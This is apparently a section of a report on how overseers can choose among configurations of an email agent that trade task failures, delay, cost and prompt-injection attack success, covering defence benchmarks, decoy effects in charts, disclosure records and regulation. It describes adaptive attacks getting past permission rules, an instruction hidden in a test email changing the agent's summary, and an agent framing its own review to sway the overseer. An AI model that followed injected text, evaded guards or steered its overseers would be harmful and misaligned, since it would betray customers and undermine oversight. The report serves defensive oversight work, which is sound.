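The firm should still retest after it changes the model or a guard, and when a much stronger attack or attacking model appears. It should include configurations that earlier tests ruled out, since those tests would have ruled out CaMeL. Repeating only the old attacks would not show whether new ones succeed.

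The firm can also limit how many attempts an attacker gets. If it could recognise failed attacks and block a sender after five, the 25-attempt figure for C would fall from 90% to 38%. But an attacker can open new email accounts, and blocking senders by mistake would shut out honest customers.

### Guarantees that follow from design

Some protections do not depend on recognising an attack. For example, the firm could program its payment system to send refunds only to the card that paid for the order. If the rule has no errors and the agent cannot change it, attackers could not make the agent send a refund to another card, however many emails they wrote. On a plot of attack success against the number of attempts, the line for redirecting refunds would stay at zero.

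*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary program code checked each response before the user saw it, there were no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent's permission rules on a small open model. Standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An adaptive attack designed to get around the rules succeeded 2.6% of the time. An attacker who can adapt could still use the standard attack and succeed 4.2% of the time, so the lower figure does not mean that adapting makes attackers weaker. They warn that their adaptive attack may have been weak, because disguising it from Progent may also have made the agent less likely to follow it. They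 used few tasks, and they build security tools based on the same approach.

In that test, Progent also cut the share of tasks completed under standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. On a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, Ma and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of attack-free tasks with no defence and only 6.7% with Progent. It completed 43.3% with ROPE, so strict rules do not always reduce task completion this much.

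A guarantee covers only what its rule controls. Narisetty and colleagues point out that rules on actions do not stop an attacker from making an agent write a misleading summary. They regard tasks that require acting on untrusted text as the hardest open problem. Much of the email agent's work involves such tasks. The refund rule can ensure that the money goes back to the original card, but the agent still has to decide from a stranger's email whether to issue the refund.

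## What do people choose when they are shown a front?

An overseer can see an accurate front and still choose badly, because people misread charts and can be swayed by small changes to them. Researchers have tested for both problems, but in choices about lakes, gyms and lottery tickets rather than AI systems.

### Finding good options with a diagram

In *Human Interpretation of Trade-Off Diagrams in Multi-Objective Problems*, Oprean, Spence and colleagues (2019) asked 142 people to manage a lake beside a factory. Releasing more waste earns more money but lowers water quality and makes the lake more likely to tip into a worse state. Each participant made nine decisions about how much waste to release over 100 years. The first three decisions had one objective (money), the next three added water quality, and the last three added the chance of avoiding the tipping point. Within each set of three,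 participants adjusted one slider, then two, then three, each controlling a different period.

Some participants had an interactive diagram that changed as they moved the sliders. Others saw six fixed examples of slider settings and their results. Everyone earned more money for choosing settings closer to the Pareto front.

The researchers measured success with a Pareto score, which is the share of randomly generated settings that lie further from the front than the participant's choice. Someone who beats 74 of 100 random settings scores 0.74, and someone who chooses at random scores 0.5 on average. The two groups differed reliably in four decisions:

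| Objectives | Sliders | Interactive diagram | Fixed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

The interactive diagram helped with one or two objectives but hurt with three, where people who used it did slightly worse than chance. Oprean and colleagues suggest that people with fixed examples did better there because they had to think harder about how the lake worked, or because they copied a good example. Copying probably explains little, because the researchers picked the six examples at random and the best of six would score about 0.86 on average, far above the 0.57 that people with fixed examples scored.

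These participants had to find the front themselves, but a computer can do that for an overseer, so a second result is more relevant to someone who already has the front. In the decisions with two objectives, people with the interactive diagram mostly made similar choices and favoured water quality more often, while the other group's choices varied more. The lake and the payment were the same for both groups, so the form of the display affected which trade-off people preferred.

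Half the participants saw the real names of the objectives, and the others saw only letters. Those who saw real names correctly answered 59% of questions about how the system worked, compared with 28% for the others. But they scored lower in two of the decisions about money alone (0.78 against 0.92, and 0.82 against 0.93), perhaps because some of them limited pollution even though the task was only to earn as much as possible. The paper recommends adding context to improve decisions, but its scores support only the claim that context improves understanding.

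### How a dominated option sways the choice

Leaving a dominated option on a chart can change which of the other options people choose, even if nobody should choose the dominated one. Psychologists have found that adding an option slightly worse than one of the others often makes that other option more popular, which they call the decoy effect or attraction effect. One explanation is that people find a choice easier to justify when it is clearly better than another option.

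*The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic, 2016) tested whether adding an inferior option changes what people choose from a scatterplot. In the first experiment, 305 people each chose a gym. One gym scored 5 for cleanliness and 2 for the variety of its machines, and the other scored the reverse, so neither dominated the other. Some participants saw only these two gyms, while others also saw a decoy that matched one gym on its strong point and was a point worse on its weak one. About half the participants saw the options in a table and half in a scatterplot.

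On the scatterplot, adding a decoy beside the cleaner gym raised that gym's share of choices by 18 percentage points. Adding one beside the gym with more variety raised that gym's share by only 3 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance with about 50 people in each group. Together, these results suggest that moving the decoy from one gym to the other changes each gym's share by about 21 points. Only one person chose a decoy, so people evidently saw that the decoys were worse.

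The second experiment had more options on each chart but fewer people. Each of 73 participants chose lottery tickets from 20 charts and received real money if their tickets won. Every chart had two tickets that no other ticket dominated, one with a better chance of winning and one with a bigger prize. A cluster of 10 to 20 worse tickets appeared near one of the two. Participants saw each pair twice, with the cluster moved from one ticket to the other. Moving it shifted choices by 15 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 10 to 22. That average excludes people who always took the ticket with the best chance of winning. Counting them as unaffected lowers it to about 10 points.

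Configuration E could act as a decoy in the same way. Only C dominates E, which is slightly slower, more expensive and less secure than C, so leaving E on the chart may push viewers towards C. C may well be the best choice, but E's presence is not a reason to pick it.

A plot with only two axes can create more decoys. On a plot of failed tasks against attack success, C also appears to dominate B, because the plot leaves out delay and cost, where B is better. The plot would then have two apparent decoys for C and none for A or D. A firm that wanted approval for A could add a decoy deliberately, such as a second version of A that failed 11% of tasks instead of 10%.

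Removing dominated options doesn't eliminate every such influence. People also tend to avoid extremes and choose something in the middle, which psychologists call the compromise effect. For example, configuration D, which fails 35% of tasks, might look moderate beside F, which fails 100%. Neither experiment tested this, but it is a reason to leave F off the chart and mention it in a note.

### Ways to reduce the effect

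Hiding E would stop it from acting as a decoy, but an overseer might still want to know about it because it could join the front if the available options or the test results changed. Dimara and colleagues similarly say that hiding options is safe only if the chart includes everything the viewer cares about.

Dimara, Bailly and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating the Attraction Effect with Visualizations*, tried two other methods with the lottery tickets:

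| Method | Shift without it (points) | Shift with it (points) | Reduction, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline the tickets on the front in orange | 11 | 5 | 6 (−1 to 12) |
| Delete unwanted tickets until one is left | 8 | 1.3 | 7 (2 to 11) |

About 200 people took part in each test. The evidence for outlining the front is weak, since the interval for its effect includes zero. People who saw the outlines finished in about a quarter of the time, but they chose a dominated ticket slightly more often, so the outlines may have made them less careful.

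Deleting tickets worked better, but it took about 42 seconds per choice instead of 19, and the extra time may itself have helped people think. In 65% of trials, participants deleted one of the two best tickets while at least one decoy was still on the screen, so clearing away the decoys can't fully explain the improvement. About 20 extra seconds would be negligible for an overseer who approves one configuration for thousands of emails a day.

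### Tables, bar charts and heat maps

The decoy effect also occurs when options are shown in a table. Jeong, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Impacts of Visualizations on Decoy Effects*, asked about 470 people to choose between subscriptions and similar purchases, using a table or one of four kinds of chart. Across all formats, 64.8% chose the option the decoy was meant to favour when the decoy was present, and 53.8% chose it without the decoy. The effect was especially strong with tables. It was also statistically significant with scatterplots and parallel coordinates, where each objective has its own vertical axis and each option is a line crossing all of them.

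The effect was not significant with two kinds of bar chart, and Jeong and colleagues conclude that bar charts reduce it. Their evidence is too weak for that conclusion. Only about 45 to 50 people saw each version, the effect was close to significant with one of the bar charts, and they report no direct test of whether the effect was smaller with bar charts than with tables. The favoured option was also cheaper per item, so some people who switched to it may have had a good reason.

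Participants also filled in a questionnaire about how they make decisions. People who described themselves as rational were about as susceptible as everyone else.

Other researchers have compared charts for problems with many objectives. Dy, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Visualization Design for Effective Multi-Objective Decision Making*, varied the number of options and objectives and tested four displays:

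- A heat map is a table with each cell coloured by its value.
- A scatterplot matrix has a small plot for every pair of objectives, which means six plots for the email agent.
- Parallel coordinates have one axis per objective, as described above.
- A radar chart places the axes like the spokes of a wheel and draws each option as a closed shape around the centre.

People decided faster with heat maps, but no display had a strong advantage in accuracy. The results suggest that people consider only a limited number of objectives, however many the chart includes. People who often used charts did better, so training may help.

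A coloured table would therefore be a sensible default for the email agent's six configurations. It keeps the exact numbers and seems at least as easy to use as the alternatives. But the overseer may ignore a fifth or sixth column. In *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front*, a survey of methods for helping people choose from a front, Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023) warn that even three or four objectives can be overwhelming.

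### Showing a few options at a time

An alternative is to show people one or two options, ask what they would like to change, and search again. This also suits people who don't know their priorities in advance. Osika and colleagues cite research suggesting that people often work out their preferences only when they have to choose.

In the reference-point method, the overseer states a target for each objective and a program finds the configuration that comes closest. Suppose the overseer asks for 12% failed tasks, 6 seconds, 15% attack success and 4 cents. No configuration meets all four targets. As in the Chebyshev method, the program picks the configuration whose worst miss is smallest. Here, each miss is measured as a share of its column's range from A to E. B's worst miss is on attack success, where it is 11 points too high in a range of 26, or 42%. The worst miss is 58% for A, 60% for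 C and 92% for D, so the program shows B.

The overseer may then decide that B's 26% attack success rate is too high, and relax the targets for delay and cost to 12 seconds and 7 cents. C now meets every target, so the program shows it. The overseer has learned how much more delay and money the extra protection requires, without setting any weights.

With NIMBUS, the overseer requests changes to one option instead of setting targets. For each objective, they say whether to improve it, improve it up to a set level, keep it as it is, let it get worse, or ignore it. If an overseer started from B and asked to reduce attack success, keep failed tasks at 14% or below, and let delay and cost rise, the program would find C.

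NAUTILUS starts from a point that is worse than the options on the front and improves every objective at each step. The overseer chooses the direction, and options drop out as the path moves away from them. For the email agent, leaving out F, the steps might be:

| Step | Failed tasks (%) | Delay (s) | Attack success (%) | Cost (cents) | Front options still within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
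| Start | 40 | 15 | 35 | 9 | A, B, C, D |
| 1 | 30 | 13 | 31 | 8 | A, B, C |
| 2 | 20 | 12 | 28 | 7 | B, C |

The overseer gives nothing up at any step, which may help people who dislike losses more than they value gains. But each step rules out some options. The move from the start to step 1 rules out D, the most secure configuration apart from F, even though the move looks like a pure improvement.

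A decision map keeps more of the front in view. It plots two objectives and draws a separate front for each limit on a third, like contour lines. With failed tasks and attack success on the axes, the email agent's map would have these points:

| Longest delay allowed | Front of failed tasks and attack success |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | A (10%, 30%), B (14%, 26%), D (35%, 4%), F (100%, 0%) |
| 12 seconds | A (10%, 30%), C (12%, 9%), D (35%, 4%), F (100%, 0%) |

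Allowing 7 more seconds replaces B with C. The map leaves out cost, which would need a second map or a slider.

The first three methods show only part of the front, so the starting point matters. *ParetoChat* cites Korhonen and Wallenius (1997), who found that people often stop after a few rounds and that their final choice can depend on where they began. An overseer who starts from A and gets tired might approve something close to A. The firm could have the overseer start from two very different configurations and see whether they make the same choice both times.

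### Asking for a trade-off in plain language

Even these methods require people to answer in a fixed form. *ParetoChat*, published in October 2026 by a researcher at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, describes a system that accepts ordinary sentences. A language model turns a request such as "find something in between" into weights, limits, priorities or a reference point. A conventional optimisation program then finds a matching option, and the language model explains the result and the settings that produced it.

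The main test had no human participants. Another language model played the decision maker, and a hidden formula scored each option it saw. The problems were standard puzzles, such as choosing which items to pack within a weight limit. For packing with three objectives and a hidden formula that was a weighted sum, the results over 30 runs were:

| Method | Options reviewed per run | Runs that found the best option | Average shortfall (%) |
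|---|---|---|---|
| NIMBUS | 17.8 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Reference points | 18.1 | 7 | 1.6 |
| ParetoChat | 6.1 | 1 | 4.2 |
| ParetoChat, told to keep searching | 10.9 | 9 | 1.7 |

The shortfall is how far the final choice fell below the best option, as a share of the gap between the best and worst options on the front. ParetoChat needed about a third as many options as the other methods and still got fairly close to the best option. When the hidden formula was not a weighted sum, ParetoChat had the largest average shortfall of the three methods on all four types of problem.

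These results show that the search works when someone describes their preferences clearly and consistently, but not how people would use it. Gemini 2.5 Pro both played the decision maker and ran ParetoChat, so the requests may have been unusually easy to interpret. Using a simulated decision maker also doesn't test whether people would get tired or be swayed by a decoy.

The paper also describes translation errors in a trial on past courier assignments. When the user asked for the lowest delivery delay the system could achieve, the model reused its previous weighted sum, with a weight of 0.8 on delivery delay, and returned the same 288 minutes. Asked again, it raised the weight to 0.9 and reached 285 minutes. It gave delivery delay strict priority only when the user named the lexicographic method.

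Those errors made a difference of 3 minutes in 288, but a similar one could matter much more for the email agent. Suppose the overseer asks for the fewest failed tasks, provided that at most 10% of attacks succeed. If the model treats the 10% as a limit, it chooses C. If it instead gives failed tasks a weight of 0.95 and attack success a weight of 0.05, it chooses A, which has the lower score (11.0 against 11.85 for C) but lets 30% of attacks succeed. ParetoChat displays its settings so that users can correct them, but an overseer who used plain language to avoid setting weights may not notice that the weights are wrong.

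### When an AI system explains its own trade-offs

The firm might also have the email agent explain its own front to the overseer. This would be convenient because the agent could answer follow-up questions, but it would also give the agent some influence over its own review.

The explanation could mislead without containing anything false. In the gym experiment, one accurate but irrelevant point moved choices by up to 18 percentage points. A model that decides which configurations to compare, and in what order, has many more ways to affect the choice, whether or not training has biased it towards one. For example, if it always introduced C by comparing it with E, E would act as a decoy.

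People may also accept a recommendation too readily. Dimara and colleagues cite research in which pilots accepted clearly inferior flight plans from an automated system. An overseer who reads "C offers the best balance" may stop looking at the other rows.

The email agent is also vulnerable because attackers can write to it. If it reads the test emails while summarising the results, an instruction hidden in one of them could change the summary. The firm could reduce this risk by having a separate model, which receives only the table of numbers, write the explanation. An ordinary program should work out which configurations are on the front. The overseer should see the full table beside the explanation, so that they can check any statement about delay or attack success against a number that the model did not write.

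### From gyms and lakes to AI systems

None of these experiments tested people who oversee AI systems, and none showed participants an attack success rate. Most participants in the decoy studies were members of the public recruited online. Those in the lake study averaged about 22 years old and had "different academic backgrounds", so many were probably students. Participants were choosing a gym for themselves or earning a few dollars, whereas an overseer decides on behalf of customers, with more time and much higher stakes.

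Some of these differences should make an overseer harder to sway. Earlier studies cited by Dimara and colleagues found a weaker decoy effect among people who knew the subject or had strong preferences. E should therefore have less influence on a risk officer who has already decided to allow at most 10% of attacks to succeed.

However, the same paper cites evidence that the effect is stronger when people expect to justify their choice. Overseers usually have to, so accountability may make them more susceptible to it. An overseer can easily write in a report that C is better than E on every measure, but that is no reason to choose C over A or D.

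Displays probably affect choices about the email agent too, because they have done so with several kinds of chart and decision. The sizes of the effects probably won't be the same, because the decoy experiments had only two sensible options and two objectives, while the email agent has at least four sensible options and four objectives. Psychologists also disagree about how widely the decoy effect applies. In one earlier experiment, it disappeared when the chances of winning a bet were shown as pie charts instead of numbers.

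In a simple, direct test, researchers could give auditors and risk officers the email agent's table, with E included for half of them, and compare how many in each group chose C. They should first check that everyone can read the display, as Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic did in *Conceptual and Methodological Issues in Evaluating Multidimensional Visualizations for Decision Support*.

The main difficulty would be finding enough people. To detect a shift from 54% to 65%, like the one in the subscription study, researchers would need about 310 overseers in each group. Asking each person to make many choices, with the decoy in different places, would be more practical. The lottery experiment used this approach and measured its effect fairly precisely with only 73 people.

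## What would oversight need beyond the front itself?

The firm that wants approval usually decides which configurations to list, which tests to run and which measurements to report. An overseer who recomputed the email agent's front from the firm's table would catch an arithmetic mistake, but could not tell whether the firm had left out a configuration.

### How a missing option changes the decision

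Suppose the firm prefers configuration C and leaves D, which has strict permissions, off the list. The front is then A, B, C and F. C now looks like the only secure choice, because A and B let through 30% and 26% of attacks and F does no work. An overseer who asked for better protection than C, which lets through 9%, would hear that the only alternative is to switch the agent off.

Leaving out D can be expensive. Suppose attacks would cost $5 per task on average if every one succeeded. With the earlier prices for failed tasks and delay, C then costs a total of 76 cents per task and D costs 60 cents. At 10,000 tasks a day, the omission costs the firm and its customers $1,600 a day.

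A firm that wants approval for A could leave out C and E instead. D would then be the only working agent that lets through fewer than 26% of attacks, and it fails 35% of legitimate tasks. The overseer might conclude that security would ruin the service.

The firm could do all this without making a false statement, because options on the front stay there when others are removed. It may not intend to mislead anyone. Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*, point out that development teams without formal policies often settle trade-offs ad hoc, so the result depends on individual members' knowledge and preferences. An engineer who stops searching after finding one good configuration also leaves out the other options.

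### What the firm should disclose

To judge the choice, the overseer needs a record that contains:

- every configuration the firm tried, including those it abandoned, and why it dropped each one (with dominated options in a separate list, so that they don't act as decoys)
- the result of every test, so that the overseer can recompute the averages, the margins of error and the front
- the test attacks, their date, the number of attempts and what the attacker knew, since security figures go out of date
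- the chosen configuration, with the exact versions of its model and guards
- the reason for the choice and the name of the person who made it
- who bears each loss.

The last item matters because the front treats all losses alike, whoever suffers them. In the earlier comparison of B with C, at 10,000 tasks a day, the gains and losses fall like this:

| Effect of choosing B instead of C | Who gains or loses |
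|---|---|
| $400 a day less in running costs | The firm gains |
| 7 seconds less delay per task | Customers gain |
| 200 more failed tasks a day | Customers lose, and so do the staff who sort out the failures |
| 17 more successful attacks in every 100 attempts | Mainly the customers whose accounts attackers take over |

The firm could also leave a configuration out of this record. To guard against this, overseers could make the firm register its configurations, tests and columns before it sees any results. They could also compare the record with bills from the model's supplier. If each configuration costs $30 to test and the record lists six, a bill for $210 would suggest that the firm tested a seventh.

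### Powers to test and to refuse

Neither safeguard helps with options that the firm never tried, so an overseer also needs the power to demand new tests. The overseer could start by requesting a test of a cheaper version of C, the most secure guard. C's checking model examines every step, but most emails may only ask a question. Suppose a quarter of tasks involve a change to an account, and the firm runs the checker only on those. The average delay would be 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 12 = 6 seconds, and the average cost would be 3.25 cents. Both are close to B's figures. If most attacks try to change an account, this version might stop nearly as many as C does, but the firm would have to test it to find out.

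The overseer should also be able to commission independent measurements. Standard tests cost little compared with the losses at stake. Adaptive tests are much more expensive, so the overseer might reserve them for the firm's choice and the closest alternative.

Finally, the overseer must be able to reject the choice, ideally before launch. Once customers depend on the agent, rejecting the choice means shutting down a service, which the firm can use to argue for approval. The firm and the overseer could agree in advance on a fallback, such as running D until the firm proposes something acceptable.

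Some regulators have powers of this kind. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, sets out those of the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body. For systems it supervises directly, the office can inspect premises, order a company to give access to its AI system and explain it, and make the company keep relevant data. It can also appoint independent experts and auditors. A company that refuses risks a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

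### How a live system moves away from the approved point

An approved configuration can change after launch. We can call the measurements of the system as it currently runs its operating point. Suppose the overseer approves C. A few months later, the firm saves money by adding a router that sends 30% of emails, those that look harmless, to A:

| | C as approved | 70% C, 30% A |
|---|---|---|
| Failed legitimate tasks (%) | 12 | 11.4 |
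| Average delay (s) | 12 | 9.6 |
| Cost (cents per task) | 7 | 5.5 |
| Attack success rate (%) | 9 | 15.3 |

The firm's daily figures would show fewer failures, faster replies and lower costs. Only the attack success rate would rise, and ordinary logs do not record it. The true rate could approach 30% if attackers learn to write emails that look harmless.

Other changes can have similar effects. A busy server may skip a check that takes too long, or a supplier may update the model without changing its name. Updates can also disrupt how people work with a system. *Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) cites research showing that an update can make a model more accurate overall but less accurate on the cases where its users had learned to trust it. The people and the model together may then do worse than before.

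To catch such changes, the firm could keep a daily log of the operating point. Each entry would give the versions of the model and guards, the agent's permissions, the share of emails on each route, the share of checks skipped, and the day's delay, cost and failed tasks. It would also give the date and result of the latest attack test. Some changes would trigger a review:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
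| The firm wants to change the model, a guard or a permission | Repeat the attack tests before release |
| More than 1% of emails bypass the checking model | Tell the overseer and restore the check |
| Delay or cost falls by a fifth with no approved change | Find out whether the system is skipping a protection |
| Researchers publish a much stronger attack | Run new adaptive tests |
| An attack succeeds against a real customer | Report it and review the approval |

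The third trigger treats an improvement as a warning because the router would have produced an unexplained saving. The log would also reveal the router much sooner than attack tests would, since the share of emails on each route would show the change on the first day. With attack tests, the firm would need about 420 attacks before the change and 420 after it to reliably detect a rise from 9% to 15.3%, by the formula in the section on measurement.

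Requiring approval for every small adjustment would discourage improvements. The overseer could instead approve limits, for example at most 15% failed tasks, 15 seconds of latency and a 10% attack success rate on every route. The firm could then make C faster or cheaper without asking, as long as it repeated the attack tests.

### What current rules require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a disclosure record. In the European Commission's online edition, *Article 11* requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. This documentation is for national authorities and the outside bodies that assess compliance. Smaller firms may use a simplified form.

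The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the provider to document its main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise, and any trade-offs made in the technical solutions it adopted to comply with the act. The provider must also include dated and signed test logs and reports, and describe changes over the system's life, including any planned in advance, and how it will monitor performance after release.

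A firm could probably satisfy these requirements by explaining why it accepted B's weaker protection, without mentioning C. Annex IV does not require providers to document rejected alternatives or their measurements. The phrase "all test reports" more naturally refers to tests of the system that the provider released, although someone might argue that it includes tests of abandoned configurations.

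Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, and resilience against outsiders who try to change its behaviour. It sets no number, so it does not settle whether 9% or 26% is acceptable. Providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article does not require them to state an attack success rate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

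*Article 14*, on human oversight, concerns people who watch a system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answers. The article does not give them a say in which configuration is chosen. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the act concentrates on providers and does too little about how design and context cause the bias. A configuration that sends staff hundreds of routine alerts might be one such cause.

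Under the July amendments, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. An agent that handles refunds for a shop would probably not count as high-risk, so the firm in the running example may never have to write this documentation.

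An Australian government standard for public agencies covers more of the relevant measurements. Under *Statement 12*, agencies must choose several metrics, and the suggested ones include latency, resistance to attack and financial measures. Agencies must then assess the trade-offs between metrics, document them, make sure stakeholders understand them, and consider them when selecting a model. An agency could do much of this with a front, though the standard does not call for publishing the rejected options.

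American federal policy relies on voluntary measures, such as the AI risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Fazelpour notes that in the framework, NIST asks researchers for guidance on trade-offs between qualities such as reliability, fairness and interpretability. NIST cannot use the framework to compel firms to disclose anything.

In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety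 Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force.

An outside auditor could ask to see rejected configurations, but a promise to hire one does not guarantee that anyone will ask. Much depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that without rules for auditors, careless ones can undercut those who do the work properly. Both writers work for companies that sell audits and stand to gain from rules that favour established firms, but the problem they describe is real, because a firm that can choose its auditor may prefer one who won't ask about D.

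None of these rules or commitments specifically requires a company to disclose the alternatives it rejected, so an overseer who wants to see them will usually have to ask.

### When a measured trade-off is not a real one

Even with a complete record, the overseer might still ask the wrong question. Fazelpour, a philosopher who studies AI, argues that a trade-off between two measured properties of a model need not be a trade-off between the values those measurements stand for. This three-part argument concerns accuracy, fairness and interpretability, but Fazelpour suggests it may apply to other trade-offs too.

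A measurement may be a poor guide to what people care about. One health care model used patients' spending as a measure of their medical need. Spending was especially unreliable for Black patients, so a model that predicted it accurately was unfair to them. Choosing a point on the front between accuracy and fairness would not have fixed this mistake, but a better measure of need could have improved both. The email agent's figures could have a similar flaw. If customers refused by D get their refunds by phone a few minutes later, a 35% failure rate overstates the harm to them.

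A model is also usually one part of a larger system. A less accurate model can lead to more accurate decisions if the people who use it understand it better or if its mistakes differ from theirs. Suppose the firm runs D but passes 25 of every 35 failed tasks to staff, who complete them at $2 each. Failed tasks fall to 10%, the same as for A. If attackers cannot fool the staff, the attack success rate stays at 4%, so the firm no longer has to give up usefulness to get security.

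Finally, effects change over time. An interpretable model may start out less accurate but become more accurate later, because people can see and correct its mistakes.

Fazelpour also warns against assuming that a requirement must greatly reduce accuracy. Let N be the set of models whose error is within ε of the lowest available, and R the set that meets the requirement. If the two sets overlap, the requirement adds at most ε to the error. For the email agent, let ε be 2 percentage points of failed tasks, so N contains A and C. If the requirement is an attack success rate of at most 10%, R contains C, D, E and F. C is in both sets, so the requirement adds at most 2 percentage points of failed tasks, although it also adds delay and cost. With a limit of 8%, R contains only D and F, and the sets no longer overlap.

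The front is still useful despite this objection, because the firm can count the staff as part of the configuration and measure the result. Adding staff to D raises the cost from 2 to 52 cents per task, and a quarter of customers may wait hours for a reply. The firm now has to trade security against money and time, rather than against usefulness. Fazelpour accepts this, and writes that looking at the wider system often reveals new tensions between values. The objection is also weaker for delay and cost, which people care about more or less directly, than for attack success in a laboratory test.

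Fazelpour complains that existing documentation describes models and data but says little about how people work with them or how firms manage updates. The overseer should therefore ask for a disclosure record that covers the staff and procedures around the agent, and for a list of alternatives that includes changes to them.

### Justifying the choice

Sanderson and colleagues compare five ways to resolve conflicts between ethical aims such as accuracy, privacy and fairness:

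- Pick the most important aim and ignore the rest. This is quick, but they associate it with "ethics washing", a show of concern with little effort behind it.
- Give up some of one aim to reduce a risk, then add safeguards. For example, a bank might collect images of customers' faces to stop impostors, then protect the images with extra security.
- Map how each design option affects each aim before building anything.
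- Score each option on several characteristics and rank the options by a weighted sum.
- Test the choice against conditions borrowed from medical ethics.

The mapping resembles a front. The ranking has the weaknesses of any weighted sum, so it could never select B. The approach from medical ethics adds six conditions that a developer must meet before overriding one aim for another. The developer must have a stronger justification for the aim it favours and a realistic chance of achieving it. There must be no morally preferable alternative. The developer must also override the other aim as little as possible, minimise the harm, and treat everyone affected impartially.

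If the firm chooses B over C for speed, it would have to show that customers leave when replies take 12 seconds. It would also have to explain why it could not make C faster and what it will do for the additional customers who lose their accounts. It could not count its own $400 a day and ignore their losses. The condition about alternatives also gives the overseer a reason to demand the full list of options, since nobody can rule out a better one by looking only at the one the firm chose.

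Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that two teams could apply these conditions to the same conflict and reach different answers, and that AI developers lack the shared goals and professional accountability of doctors. They recommend that developers look for conflicts at the start of a project, set priorities, and document why they made each trade-off. The comparison rests on argument, so it remains unclear which approach leads to better decisions in practice.

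### When overseers disagree

Several overseers may review the same system and want different things. Under the July amendments to the AI Act, bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority. The amendments require the two to cooperate but do not specify how to settle a disagreement about a trade-off.

Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, argue against dropping measures to simplify such conflicts. They point out that groups understand a concept such as fairness differently and each measure of it reflects one group's view, so dropping a measure leaves that group unrepresented. They suggest keeping the conflicting measures and working out how much inconsistency is acceptable. However, a front with too many measures includes nearly every option.

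With a few columns, a front can at least show how far apart people are. Suppose a security auditor will accept an attack success rate of at most 10%, a consumer body at most 15% failed tasks, and the finance director at most 5 cents per task. No configuration meets all three limits, but the table shows the smallest concession that each person could make alone:

| Who gives way | Smallest change | Configuration it allows |
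|---|---|---|
| Finance director | 2 cents more per task | C |
| Security auditor | 16 points more attack success | B |
| Consumer body | 20 points more failed tasks | D |

The finance director's concession looks the easiest, though it costs $200 at 10,000 tasks a day. The table doesn't determine who should give way, so someone still needs the authority to make the final decision.

Exact figures may also make agreement harder. Fazelpour notes that organisations sometimes keep a goal vague on purpose, because people who would never agree on a precise definition can all accept a loose one. "Strong protection at reasonable speed" might satisfy all three people until they see the numbers. For the email agent, that agreement would be of little use, because the firm could run A and claim to have kept to it.

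### What attackers could learn

A published front could help attackers as well as overseers. Suppose C's 9% attack success rate comes from 100 test attacks. Of these, 80 ask for a refund, and 2 succeed. The other 20 try to change a delivery address, and 7 succeed. An attacker who saw this breakdown would stop asking for refunds. If every attacker switched to address changes, the attack success rate would rise from 9% to 35%.

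The overseer needs this breakdown in more detail than the public does, because it shows where the firm should add protection. The firm could give the overseer the full record in confidence and publish only the four columns, the date and strength of the attack tests, and the reason for the choice. It could release the breakdown once it has fixed the weakness. The AI Act's technical documentation similarly goes to authorities and assessors, and the AI Office must consider confidentiality when it publishes its decisions.

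Secrecy is a limited defence because attackers can discover the weakness themselves by sending both kinds of email and seeing which works, and they can share what they learn. Secrecy also protects the firm from embarrassment, which gives it a reason to exaggerate the danger of publishing. The overseer, who has seen the full record, should therefore decide which parts stay confidential and for how long.
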